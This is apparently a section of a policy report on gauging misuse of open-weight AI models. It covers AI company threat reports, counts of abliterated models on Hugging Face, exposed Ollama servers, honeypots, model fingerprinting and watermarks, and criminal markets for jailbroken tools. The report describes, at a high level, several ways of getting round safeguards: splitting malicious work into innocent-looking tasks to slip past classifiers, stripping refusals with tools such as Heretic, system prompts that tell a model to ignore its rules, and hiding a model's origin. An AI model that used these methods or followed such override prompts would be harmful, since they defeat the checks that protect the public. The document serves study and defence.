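Some results are dangerous to publish, because an attacker could use even a ranking to choose which model to download. OpenAI described its worst-case training only in outline and kept the modified models private. The advisory board for the trial by Hong and colleagues weighed the risks of publication before authorising it.

Reflection AI had several key steps left out of the scoring guide for its novice trial so that the guide could not help an attacker. This was sensible, but it means a plan could score highly while missing an essential step. Outsiders can't tell how much the omission affected the results.

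Secrecy may also make the public record too reassuring. An evaluator can safely announce that a model gave novices no help, but might not publish a finding that it helped them a great deal. If so, a government that relied on published studies would underestimate the danger. Officials could guard against this by asking evaluators to register every trial with them before it starts and to report the result confidentially, whatever it is.

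## Misuse reports from AI companies

Companies that run AI models as a service see users' requests, and several publish threat reports on the malicious users they ban. These reports provide evidence of actual misuse, whereas tests can show only that a model would help a criminal. Most of the reports' evidence concerns closed models, so officials have to judge how much of it applies to open-weight models.

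### How a company finds malicious users

The way people use their accounts can help AI companies infer where they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few ChatGPT accounts used to draft emails to US state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. The users connected through VPNs, which hide a person's location, and were mostly active during Chinese business hours. Those hours are the same in Hong Kong and on the mainland, but the users typed in simplified characters, which are standard only on the mainland. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland.

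Companies also run classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of prohibited content. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its investigators then traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models.

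Classifiers work less well when each request looks innocent. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but it refused less consistently when he split the work into small web-development tasks. In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

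Tips from outside can reveal misuse that a company's own systems miss. OpenAI began investigating a Russian account that wrote articles about African politics after a lead from Meta, which had found suspicious Facebook pages. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a propagandist in Kenya. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, led Anthropic to a user who was writing for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

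Investigators at AI companies can also search the internet for text that their own model produced. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. Since all six came from the same batch, OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably affected views more than the use of AI did. Such comparisons help estimate damage, but OpenAI could make this one only because it had the original prompt and answer. With a self-hosted model, investigators would have the public posts and perhaps a tip, but no record of the model's output to compare them with.

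### What the companies share

AI companies publish only some of the misuse cases they find. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. Officials can use these cases to learn what malicious users have managed to do, but not how often it happens.

The number of accounts a company bans does not show how many attackers there were. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but an attacker may use several accounts or share one with others. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and a single account run by a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

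AI companies privately give other investigators much of the detail that would help them. After the dating-app case, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their store checks, and told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. It shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. The public version leaves out the names of the institutions and countries involved.

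AI companies have considerable freedom over what misuse they report to governments. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but companies describe sharing information about the fraud, hacking and propaganda that most threat reports cover as their own decision. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it informs governments, partners and the public "when relevant". An agency that depends on such sharing cannot tell whether a month with few reports reflects little misuse or a company's decision not to share.

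### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who was soon to become prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the plan was for operators to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right leanings, and use fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to politicians about her views on immigration. They would also stir up anger about living costs and US tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

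ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. The report covered all six themes except Inner Mongolia. It claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. Hardly anyone had seen them. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the campaign's YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. OpenAI probably missed some of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

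The user's other status reports described a much larger effort, with 300 operators in one province alone. A monthly report claimed that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. According to the reports, the teams relied mainly on open-weight models running on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this.

The case is good evidence that a closed model's refusal did not stop the campaign, but much weaker evidence that an open-weight model took over the work. The user mentioned experiments somewhere in the province, but nothing links the models in those experiments to the Takaichi campaign. Staff could have written the posts by hand. One Pixiv user labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not think its own models made them. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 do not generate images, so some other tool must have produced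 the cartoons.

The user's claim is still worth taking seriously because several of the user's other claims fit what outsiders had already seen. For example, the user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that one was circulating. But officials who write to their superiors have an incentive to exaggerate their use of a fashionable technology, and an "experiment" may have been brief. The teams probably did have these models and try them, but we don't know how much they relied on them.

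OpenAI learned all this because the user was careless. The user's colleagues could run Qwen on their own machines, but the user submitted a confidential report to an American company's service, the same one that had refused to help with the plan. If the user had asked Qwen to polish the report instead, OpenAI would have had only the refused request from October, with no evidence that the plan was carried out. The unusual hashtag also helped, because investigators could not have distinguished posts with a common hashtag from ordinary political argument.

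### Chinese operators who still used American models

Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described Chinese propagandists who had made the opposite choice. One group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. A second group produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. Both used VPNs to get round OpenAI's block on users in China, although they could have run Chinese models without a VPN. OpenAI said it could not determine why they had chosen its models.

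There are several plausible reasons. ChatGPT could make the cartoons as well as write the comments, and the posts had to pass as the work of Americans. A contractor may also lack the local models that a police unit has.

OpenAI can only find people who use OpenAI's models, which explains at least part of the puzzle. The June cases therefore show that some Chinese operators find American models worth the trouble, but not how many do.

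### Users who work with several models

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini, Google's own research, and break-ins that its security business Mandiant investigated, so it can cover malware whose authors never used Gemini. Google also runs classifiers on Gemini and disables malicious accounts.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) relies partly on the style of attackers' code. Malware from a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Coral Sleet contained green tick emojis and chatty comments, which suggest that a model wrote it but don't show which one.

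The reports also differ on how much of their work attackers delegate to AI. In March Microsoft wrote that most malicious users had models produce text, code or media while people made the decisions, and that it had not yet seen AI agents used at scale. In September Anthropic wrote that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in its report. Models improved in those six months, but Anthropic also chose its most striking cases, so the difference is a poor measure of how fast attackers' use of AI changed.

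Anthropic's report is more useful on open-weight models, because some Claude users combined Claude with models on their own machines. In the clearest example, a Claude subscriber who was probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system includes a language model that writes a dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had the warrant check removed from that component. The finished system runs entirely on local models, so when Anthropic banned the account, the subscriber lost Claude's help with software engineering but the system was unaffected.

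This is stronger evidence than the Takaichi case because Anthropic saw the engineering work itself, whereas OpenAI had only a user's description of what colleagues were doing. Anthropic does not name the local models, but a consultant is very unlikely to have had the weights of a closed model.

The table compares this case with others in which users worked with more than one model.

| Case | Work done by the closed model | Work done by the other model | Was the other model open-weight? |
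|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | ChatGPT edited status reports | Unspecified experiments | Yes, if the user's claim is true |
| Surveillance in Mali | Claude helped design and write the software | Writes dossiers on phone numbers | Almost certainly, since it runs on site |
| Chinese software for suppressing air defences | Claude built about 16 modules | Connects to the finished software on an internal network | Probably, since the user hosted it |
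| Chikungunya platform | Claude answered requests it would accept | Took requests that Claude would refuse | Unknown |
| Dating apps | Claude played the fake people | Suggested replies to paid workers | Unknown |

In the Malian and Chinese military cases, the users had Claude do the difficult programming and connected a local model to the resulting software. If this is common, threat reports will tend to cover how people build a system but not how they later use it.

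### Reports from developers of open-weight models

Some developers of open-weight models publish threat reports, but these don't cover privately run copies. OpenAI has released open-weight models, yet its reports describe ChatGPT accounts and customers of its hosted service. Meta has reported on fake accounts on its social networks. In 2023, according to OpenAI, Meta linked Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network, to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta can catch text from any model once someone posts it on Facebook, including text from a private copy of its own Llama, but it would struggle to tell from the post which model produced it.

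DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run hosted services where they could look for malicious users much as OpenAI does. It is unclear whether any of them regularly publishes what it finds. Some information about their users has come from Anthropic, which says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges to train their own models. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

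Anthropic could therefore read requests from people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. One user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded camera footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working on a system for a Chinese police bureau had built a tool that compares people's movements with police records. This is rare evidence about how state agencies use Chinese models, but the sample is skewed because DeepSeek picked out users of certain programming tools, and anyone who ran the weights on their own hardware could not appear in it.

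People can be wrong about which model they used. Anthropic found criminals who sold cheap access to "Claude" but supplied a different model. Google reported that Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as an independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial models. If a suspect says he used an open-weight model, police would still need to check the files on his computer.

### The companies' commercial interest

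OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and they lose business when customers choose Kimi or DeepSeek. Anthropic devotes a large part of its September report to accusing seven Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. It attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copies. These claims may be true, but they also support restrictions that would help Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the figures because only Anthropic has the logs.

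OpenAI has a similar interest. In June it described its mission as building "democratic AI", and the propaganda it exposed targeted OpenAI itself and the data centres it needs. However, OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns about energy prices and had reached almost nobody.

Both companies also publish embarrassing details, which they have little reason to invent. Anthropic admitted that Claude had helped a Chinese surveillance operation across many sessions without stopping, and OpenAI reported that Chinese propagandists had chosen its product over Chinese ones. Officials can reasonably give most weight to what a company reports about its own accounts and treat its claims about competitors as leads to check.

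### Inferring open-model misuse from closed services

Tse and colleagues suggest inferring how downloaded models are misused from the abuse of closed services. This should work best for crimes in which the offender wants help with ordinary tasks and isn't especially worried about secrecy. For example, OpenAI banned a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran romance scams against Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, flirt with victims, and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A good open-weight model could do all of this, and a gang that used one would probably organise the work in much the same way.

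Open-weight models are also capable enough for some of the more serious cases. Only one case in Anthropic's September report, which involved copying, was a misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The earliest cases date from December 2025, when the best generally available Claude model was Opus 4.5. AISI has since found open-weight models that match Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks, so attackers could now attempt much of what Anthropic saw that winter without using a closed service.

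The amount of misuse is harder to infer, because people who use open-weight models differ from those who use closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic block users in China, so a Chinese police unit has more reason than an American fraudster to run an open-weight model such as Qwen. Self-hosting also suits people who have their own hardware or whose work is secret. And some people turn to open-weight models because a closed one refused them, so their requests are probably more harmful on average than those that closed models answer.

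Refused requests may therefore be a better guide than successful ones. A company can record what people asked for even when its model declined, as OpenAI did with the Takaichi plan. A rise in refused requests for ransomware, for example, would show growing demand that an open-weight model without safeguards could meet. Companies could give governments counts of refused requests without naming users. The counts would include requests from curious teenagers and security researchers, so changes over time would be more informative than the totals.

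Bans probably make the two groups less alike. Many of the people Anthropic bans come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and other attackers used stolen keys, so their requests appeared under someone else's name. They all stayed on a service where Anthropic had a chance of finding them again. A user who responded to a ban by downloading GLM-5.3 would no longer appear in Anthropic's records, so Anthropic cannot tell from the people who return how many leave. Those with the most to hide and the skill to run their own model seem the most likely to leave.

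Even so, some people keep using a closed service when its safeguards make their work much harder. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who had spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger Claude models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI rated about level with GPT-5, had been free to download since April. The researcher may have used it too, but had kept using Claude.

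## Records from model hosting platforms and internet scans

When an AI company bans a user, it cannot see whether that person then downloads an open-weight model, but the platform hosting the model may have a record of the download. The main platform is Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2 million models by September 2025. Its public pages show which models people modify and roughly how often others download the results. Researchers also scan the internet for privately run models that accept requests from strangers. Both sources give evidence about the possession and modification of models, which model tests and threat reports mostly don't cover.

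People download abliterated models from Hugging Face and GitHub (WYSU, 2026). These sites are public, which helps monitoring because anyone can count what is on them. After members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, one of them, Andy Ogles, said such software was available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU pointed out that the two sites are not black markets.

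### What Hugging Face records

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is a folder of files with a page describing them. Anyone can look up its owner, dates, licence, tags and file list on the website, or collect them automatically with a program. Other facts are available only to Hugging Face, if it keeps them at all.

| Record | What the public can see | What only the platform could know |
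|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Totals per repository for the past month and for all time, with some missing | Which accounts or internet addresses downloaded a model, and when |
| Accounts | Username and published models | Contact details and login history |
| Gated access (users must log in and ask before downloading) | Whether a model is gated | Who asked, although the model's publisher may see this too |
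| Derivatives | The parent model, if the uploader names it | Derivatives in private repositories |
| Takedowns | Usually only that a page has gone | Who asked for the removal, and why |

Download records may be less detailed than officials expect. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) notes that Hugging Face either does not track downloads by user or does not publish that data. Gating a model behind a login helps little once somebody has copied it, because other accounts can offer the copy without a login.

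Uploaders also write most of the model descriptions. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that information about models could be missing or wrong, and that Hugging Face's protections, such as verifying organisations, were incomplete or not widely adopted. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models that found a licence specified for only 32 percent and training data disclosed for 14 percent.

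It is particularly hard for outsiders to tell why models were taken down. An account called Triangle104 published 936 compressed copies of models without safeguards, but its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The owner may have deleted the account, or Hugging Face may have removed it for breaking its rules.

A government can collect the public records without permission. Sokhansanj published the scripts used for the study, so an agency could run them every week. For records that aren't public, the simplest approach is to ask Hugging Face for totals that don't identify anyone, such as the number of accounts that downloaded a model, their countries, and the number of takedown requests. Bollinger and colleagues recommend standing data-sharing arrangements between infrastructure companies and independent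 monitors, but for a different purpose, which is to detect AI agents that have escaped human control.

In a criminal investigation, police can use a subpoena or court order to demand whatever Hugging Face holds on a particular account. Because the company is American, foreign police may need help from US authorities. These powers suit cases where police already have a suspect. Using them to list everyone who had downloaded an abliterated model would be far more intrusive, and many people on the list would probably be hobbyists and researchers.

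### The study of 8,608 repositories

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for text-generating models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. These had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, though no figure was available for 837 of them. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million.

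Models from the top five accounts made up 61 percent of the downloads, and those from the top 20 made up 86 percent. Most of the accounts appeared to belong to individuals or small teams. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good home graphics card.

To test whether the modifications worked, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. Most prompts were direct requests, for example for a phishing script aimed at elderly people. GPT-5 classified the answers, and on a sample of 300 its classifications matched Sokhansanj's own 99.3 percent of the time. On average, the unmodified models complied fully or partly with 19.2 percent of the prompts, and the modified ones with 80.0 percent. In the harmful instructions category, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent. Larger models were not consistently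 more compliant, and one with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth for compliance.

The count of repositories is uncertain because the search terms included "roleplay". It may include models that never had their refusals removed, and it will miss others with uninformative names. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, calls finding them at scale the biggest barrier to research. 10a Labs also began with keywords, but then used GPT-5 to sort the results and discarded about 30 percent of its 17,727 candidates.

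The 80 percent figure comes from a small, non-random sample. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family that could still run on local hardware, so the sample does not represent the average download. For most of the 20 modified models, the study did not test the original version, so it compares two groups of models rather than the same models before and after modification. One of the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek derivative, complied with 39 percent of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14 percent.

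The prompts also varied widely in seriousness. One was a request for instructions for making methamphetamine, while another was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and few countries outlaw such poems. The study also did not check whether the answers were correct. It is good evidence that people can easily download models that seldom refuse, but not that those models give criminals competent help. Anyone relying on the exact figures should also consult Sokhansanj (2026), a two-page notice on the study that the journal published in January.

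### Copies of copies

10a Labs counted repositories published from January 2024 to early March 2026 and separated original modifications from copies. It found 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed versions of such models, about 2.4 per original. Compression rounds the weights so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. One maker, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, from which other accounts made about 1,800 compressed versions. If Hugging Face deleted an original, the compressed versions would remain on Hugging Face and in the separate library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine.

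Removing refusals has also become much easier. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, does it with a single command. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterward. One account used the tool on models from 72 families in 79 days. A government could track how soon after each major model's release the first uncensored version appears. This would show the latest date by which someone had removed the model's safeguards, since somebody may have made a private version earlier.

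10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. The number of new programs began to climb in mid-2025, as Ollama made such models easier to install. This was months before Heretic, so the growth in models did not drive the growth in programs that use them. 10a Labs classified 411 of the programs as explicitly malicious because their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. That is evidence of intent, but a program on GitHub may have no users. The 1,643 programs together had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, an average of about seven each.

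Most of these records concern small models. In 10a Labs' collection, 41 percent of the entries were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are much smaller than the models whose hacking skills have worried CAISI and AISI. An agency concerned about cyberattacks would learn more from watching the derivatives of a few leading models than from the total number of records.

### Why downloads do not count users

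CAISI used download records to measure adoption in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek. According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. The increase looks so large partly because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, that month. CAISI also looked at derivatives, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public repositories outnumbered those from the major American developers combined.

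CAISI made a fairer comparison when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, because it counted each model's downloads one month after release. But even with this method, downloads don't measure how many people use a model. Suppose a software company tests its product on a fresh cloud machine 50 times a day and downloads the same model each time. It will add 1,500 downloads in a 30-day month. An inference provider downloads the model once and serves 100,000 customers. The public total is 1,501 downloads, and all but one come from the software company, which has hardly any users.

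The total omits copies that people get from GitHub or from ModelScope, a Chinese platform, share over BitTorrent, or pass on using a portable drive. Sokhansanj thinks that Hugging Face is still by far the most important source of uncensored models, partly because the Chinese government regulates access to them on ModelScope. This is plausible for models that people share openly. But when a criminal group or police unit downloads a model once and copies the files to all its machines, the total includes only the one download.

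The number of users could therefore be higher or lower than the number of downloads. Download counts are more useful for spotting changes, such as a sudden rise in downloads of one abliterated model, although a single new automated system could also cause such a rise.

Counts of derivatives have similar problems. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models as evidence of Qwen's influence. If these derivatives resemble the uncensored models that 10a Labs studied, many are the same model in another format.

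### Usage data from inference providers

Inference providers can measure use directly because they handle every request. OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by the amount of text they process and groups use into broad categories such as programming and role-play. Officials can use these rankings to see whether customers are moving to a new open-weight model within days of its release.

The rankings measure the amount of text rather than the number of users, so one programming agent that runs all night can outweigh hundreds of short conversations. The categories are also too broad to reveal much misuse. For example, the dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered looked like ordinary role-play.

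People who want a model without safeguards mostly have to look beyond OpenRouter, where Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 in October 2025. Unlike most providers, Venice.ai offers uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, it commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, charges $0.20 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for one of its uncensored models, and offers a version of GLM 4.7 Flash modified with Heretic. Its customers probably resemble the people who run such models privately more than OpenRouter's customers do, but many of them may just want sexual fiction or fewer moralizing responses.

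### Scanning for exposed servers

Some privately run models can be found over the internet because their owners have left them open to outside connections. Ollama, a program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and some common installation methods can do so without the owner noticing. Ollama does not require a password, so a stranger who finds the server can see which models it has and use them.

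The largest count of such servers published in 2026 comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, which continuously scans the internet. Over 293 days, the project recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts appeared only briefly. About 13 percent of all hosts, or 23,000, accounted for 76 percent of the observations, and 36 percent appeared just once.

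The most common models on these hosts belonged to the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. Almost half of the hosts offered models that could call external tools, for example to run code. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts, about one in 900, that used standard instructions telling a model to ignore its safeguards. It treats this count as a minimum because it could see only the instructions that servers revealed. The instructions show what the owner wanted from the model but don't show whether anyone used it to do harm.

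A total of 175,108 over most of a year can easily mislead, because the population of Ollama servers changes during that time. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every day for a year and measured how quickly it changes. Each day their scanner tried Ollama's usual port (a numbered channel for network traffic) at every address in IPv4, the older and still common system of internet addresses. When an address gave a valid Ollama reply, the scanner requested its list of models and software version but sent the models no prompts.

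The scans found 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. On an average day, about 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, so one home computer can count as several servers in the yearly total.

Other scans have produced very different numbers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts on a single day. Only 1,500 of the 10,600 public hosts that Censys prompted gave an answer, so exposed servers are often unusable. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated an earlier search on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. The number of servers found rose from 1,139 in September 2025 to more than 25,000, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising them. The security company Rapid7 found far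 fewer in November 2026, according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Source | Period | Exposed Ollama servers or addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | 21,100 |
| Xu and colleagues | One day, 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| Xu and colleagues | One year, to February 2026 | 152,137 |
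| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 |

The scanners in the first and fourth rows used different methods, so the fourth figure being almost two-thirds lower does not show that exposure fell. Only repeated scans by the same method can show a trend. Xu and colleagues ran such scans for a year and found that the daily number rose by 53 percent over that period, with a peak and a dip in between.

In a broader count, Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported a 63 percent rise in nine months. Some of these tools only pass requests on to other companies' models, including closed ones, so the figure is weak evidence about open-weight models.

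The scan by Xu and colleagues could not find servers behind a firewall, on IPv6 addresses, or on a port other than Ollama's default. It also left out other programs that serve models, such as vLLM. The most important gap is competent criminals, who would not leave their servers open. The careless owners that scans do find may have little in common with dangerous ones.

Finding a server's owner is often difficult too. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 16 to 19 percent of its hosts, depending on the method. But hosting companies can identify their own customers, and ten of these companies accounted for 47 percent of the observations by Xu and colleagues. A government that wanted owners to close their servers could start by asking those ten companies to warn their customers.

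### Strangers on other people's servers

A server's list of models may not reflect its owner's choices. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in its data, or 55 percent. On 1,817 of them, someone had loaded a model from a numerical internet address instead of a named library. An offender could use such a server without buying hardware or opening an account, and any complaint about the traffic would lead to the owner.

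Researchers can study these visitors by setting up decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 servers that Lenhard's company, Vectoral, disguised as badly configured model servers in late October. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request came within five hours. About three-quarters of the requests only checked which models or software the server had. Requests for a model to write something came from only about 680 addresses, or 6 percent.

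Decoys are one of the few ways to read prompts that people intend for somebody else's self-hosted model. One visitor, for instance, told the model that every safety filter was off and that it should act as an "offensive security engine". Vectoral uses the decoy data in its fraud-detection business, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. A government could run its own decoys and compare the results, but it would learn nothing about offenders who use their own machines, and the visitors would include researchers running scans like those described above.

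### Fingerprints and watermarks

Investigators who find a modified model may want to know which published model it came from. Uploaders do not always name it, and 10a Labs could not identify the origin of 777 of the 12,360 repositories it studied. If investigators have the files, they can look for a fingerprint in the weights.

The simplest fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a platform can recognise an exact copy of a file it has removed. But changing a single weight changes the hash. None of the 8,164 compressed versions that 10a Labs found would match the original file's hash.

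A more robust method compares the weights themselves. Investigators write the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculate how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for how large the numbers are overall. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. Random changes a tenth as large as the weights still leave a score of about 0.995. Rounding, abliteration and light fine-tuning typically make small changes, so a model modified in these ways should still score close to 1 against the original.

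Someone can also hide a model's origin by rearranging its internal units in a consistent way. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but puts the weights in a different order, which defeats a simple comparison. Investigators can counter this by using comparisons that ignore the order. Comparing weights cannot help much if someone has trained a new model on the old one's answers, because the two may have no weights in common. All these comparisons require the model's files, so they can help with a public repository or a seized computer but not when the only evidence is a fraudulent letter.

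For a letter, investigators would need a watermark in the text. In one common design, the program that runs the model secretly divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step and slightly favours one group. Someone who knows the secret can count the favoured words and calculate how unusual the result is:

score = (favoured words − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Here n is the number of words. A 200-word letter would contain about 100 favoured words by chance. If it contains 130, the score is 4.2, and fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked letters would score that high. If the fraudster rewrites the letter and the count drops to 110, the score is 1.4. Nearly one in ten unmarked letters would score at least that high, so the score no longer shows that the letter was watermarked.

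A fraudster using an open-weight model can avoid watermarks without rewriting the text, by running the model with a program that doesn't add them. Developers can train the model itself to produce watermarked text, but further training can weaken the watermark. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that watermarks and tools for identifying models can help researchers study how models spread, provided developers use them consistently. They also warn that such marks are fairly easy to forge, which could lead investigators to blame the wrong model.

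## Criminal forums and markets for unrestricted models

Download counts don't separate criminals from hobbyists and researchers, but people on criminal forums are more open about what they want a model for. They ask which models will write malware, complain about the results, and sell subscriptions to tools they claim never refuse a request. Security companies and academics read much of what is posted. However, an advertisement is poor evidence of what a tool can do, and some tools sold as independent AI have turned out to run on closed models.

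### How investigators watch the forums

The simplest method is scraping, in which a program visits a forum page by page and saves the posts. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, scraped eight years of posts from Dread without opening an account or writing to anyone. Dread is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that people reach through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations.

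Scraping does not reach invitation-only groups, so investigators join them under false identities and risk discovery. Criminals check who connects to their servers, according to Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats*, and a visit from a company's ordinary network can expose an investigator. Police can also seize a server, which may hold private messages and payment records. But a seizure shuts down the market, so investigators can no longer monitor it, and its users move elsewhere. After police took down RaidForums in 2022, BreachForums soon replaced it.

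Test purchases show what a tool actually does. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Lin and colleagues gained access to 212 services selling jailbroken AI and used them to write malicious code and phishing emails. All 212 ran on eight underlying services, so counting listings would have greatly exaggerated the variety on offer.

Researchers can use existing archives of forum posts instead of scraping the forums themselves. One archive, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB, holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. The centre licenses it to academic researchers, so a government department might have to work with a university, buy a commercial feed or collect its own posts.

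Forum members have not consented to being studied, but the British Society of Criminology's guidelines allow researchers to study public online communities without consent, particularly when they look at collective patterns rather than individuals. To protect members, Hughes and colleagues left the forums unnamed and altered every quotation, and Sundriyal and colleagues published no usernames and kept their raw data private. These precautions make the findings harder to check. Purchases give money to criminals, and in many countries an investigator who buys stolen data or helps with a fraud to maintain a false identity may be breaking the law.

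### What ran underneath

WormGPT became the best-known criminal AI tool in 2023. According to CybelAngel's *Uncensored LLMs*, it was based on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. Hughes and colleagues report that the sellers of an unnamed, much-publicised tool admitted in 2024 that it also ran on GPT-J. The sellers were complaining about their press coverage, and said anyone could get the same or better answers from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak.

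Other sellers have since reused the WormGPT name. The security company Cato Networks traced later versions to Grok, xAI's commercial model, and to Mixtral, one of Mistral's open-weight models, as reported in The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*. In both cases, the sellers had written a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the customer's input) to make the model ignore its own rules.

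Google traced Xanthorox to jailbroken commercial models, including Gemini, although its seller had advertised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Free software such as LibreChat-AI and Open WebUI connected the parts of the service. Google was well placed to discover this because part of the service ran through accounts with Google, which it then closed. An outside researcher who relied on the advertisement would have recorded Xanthorox as a self-hosted model.

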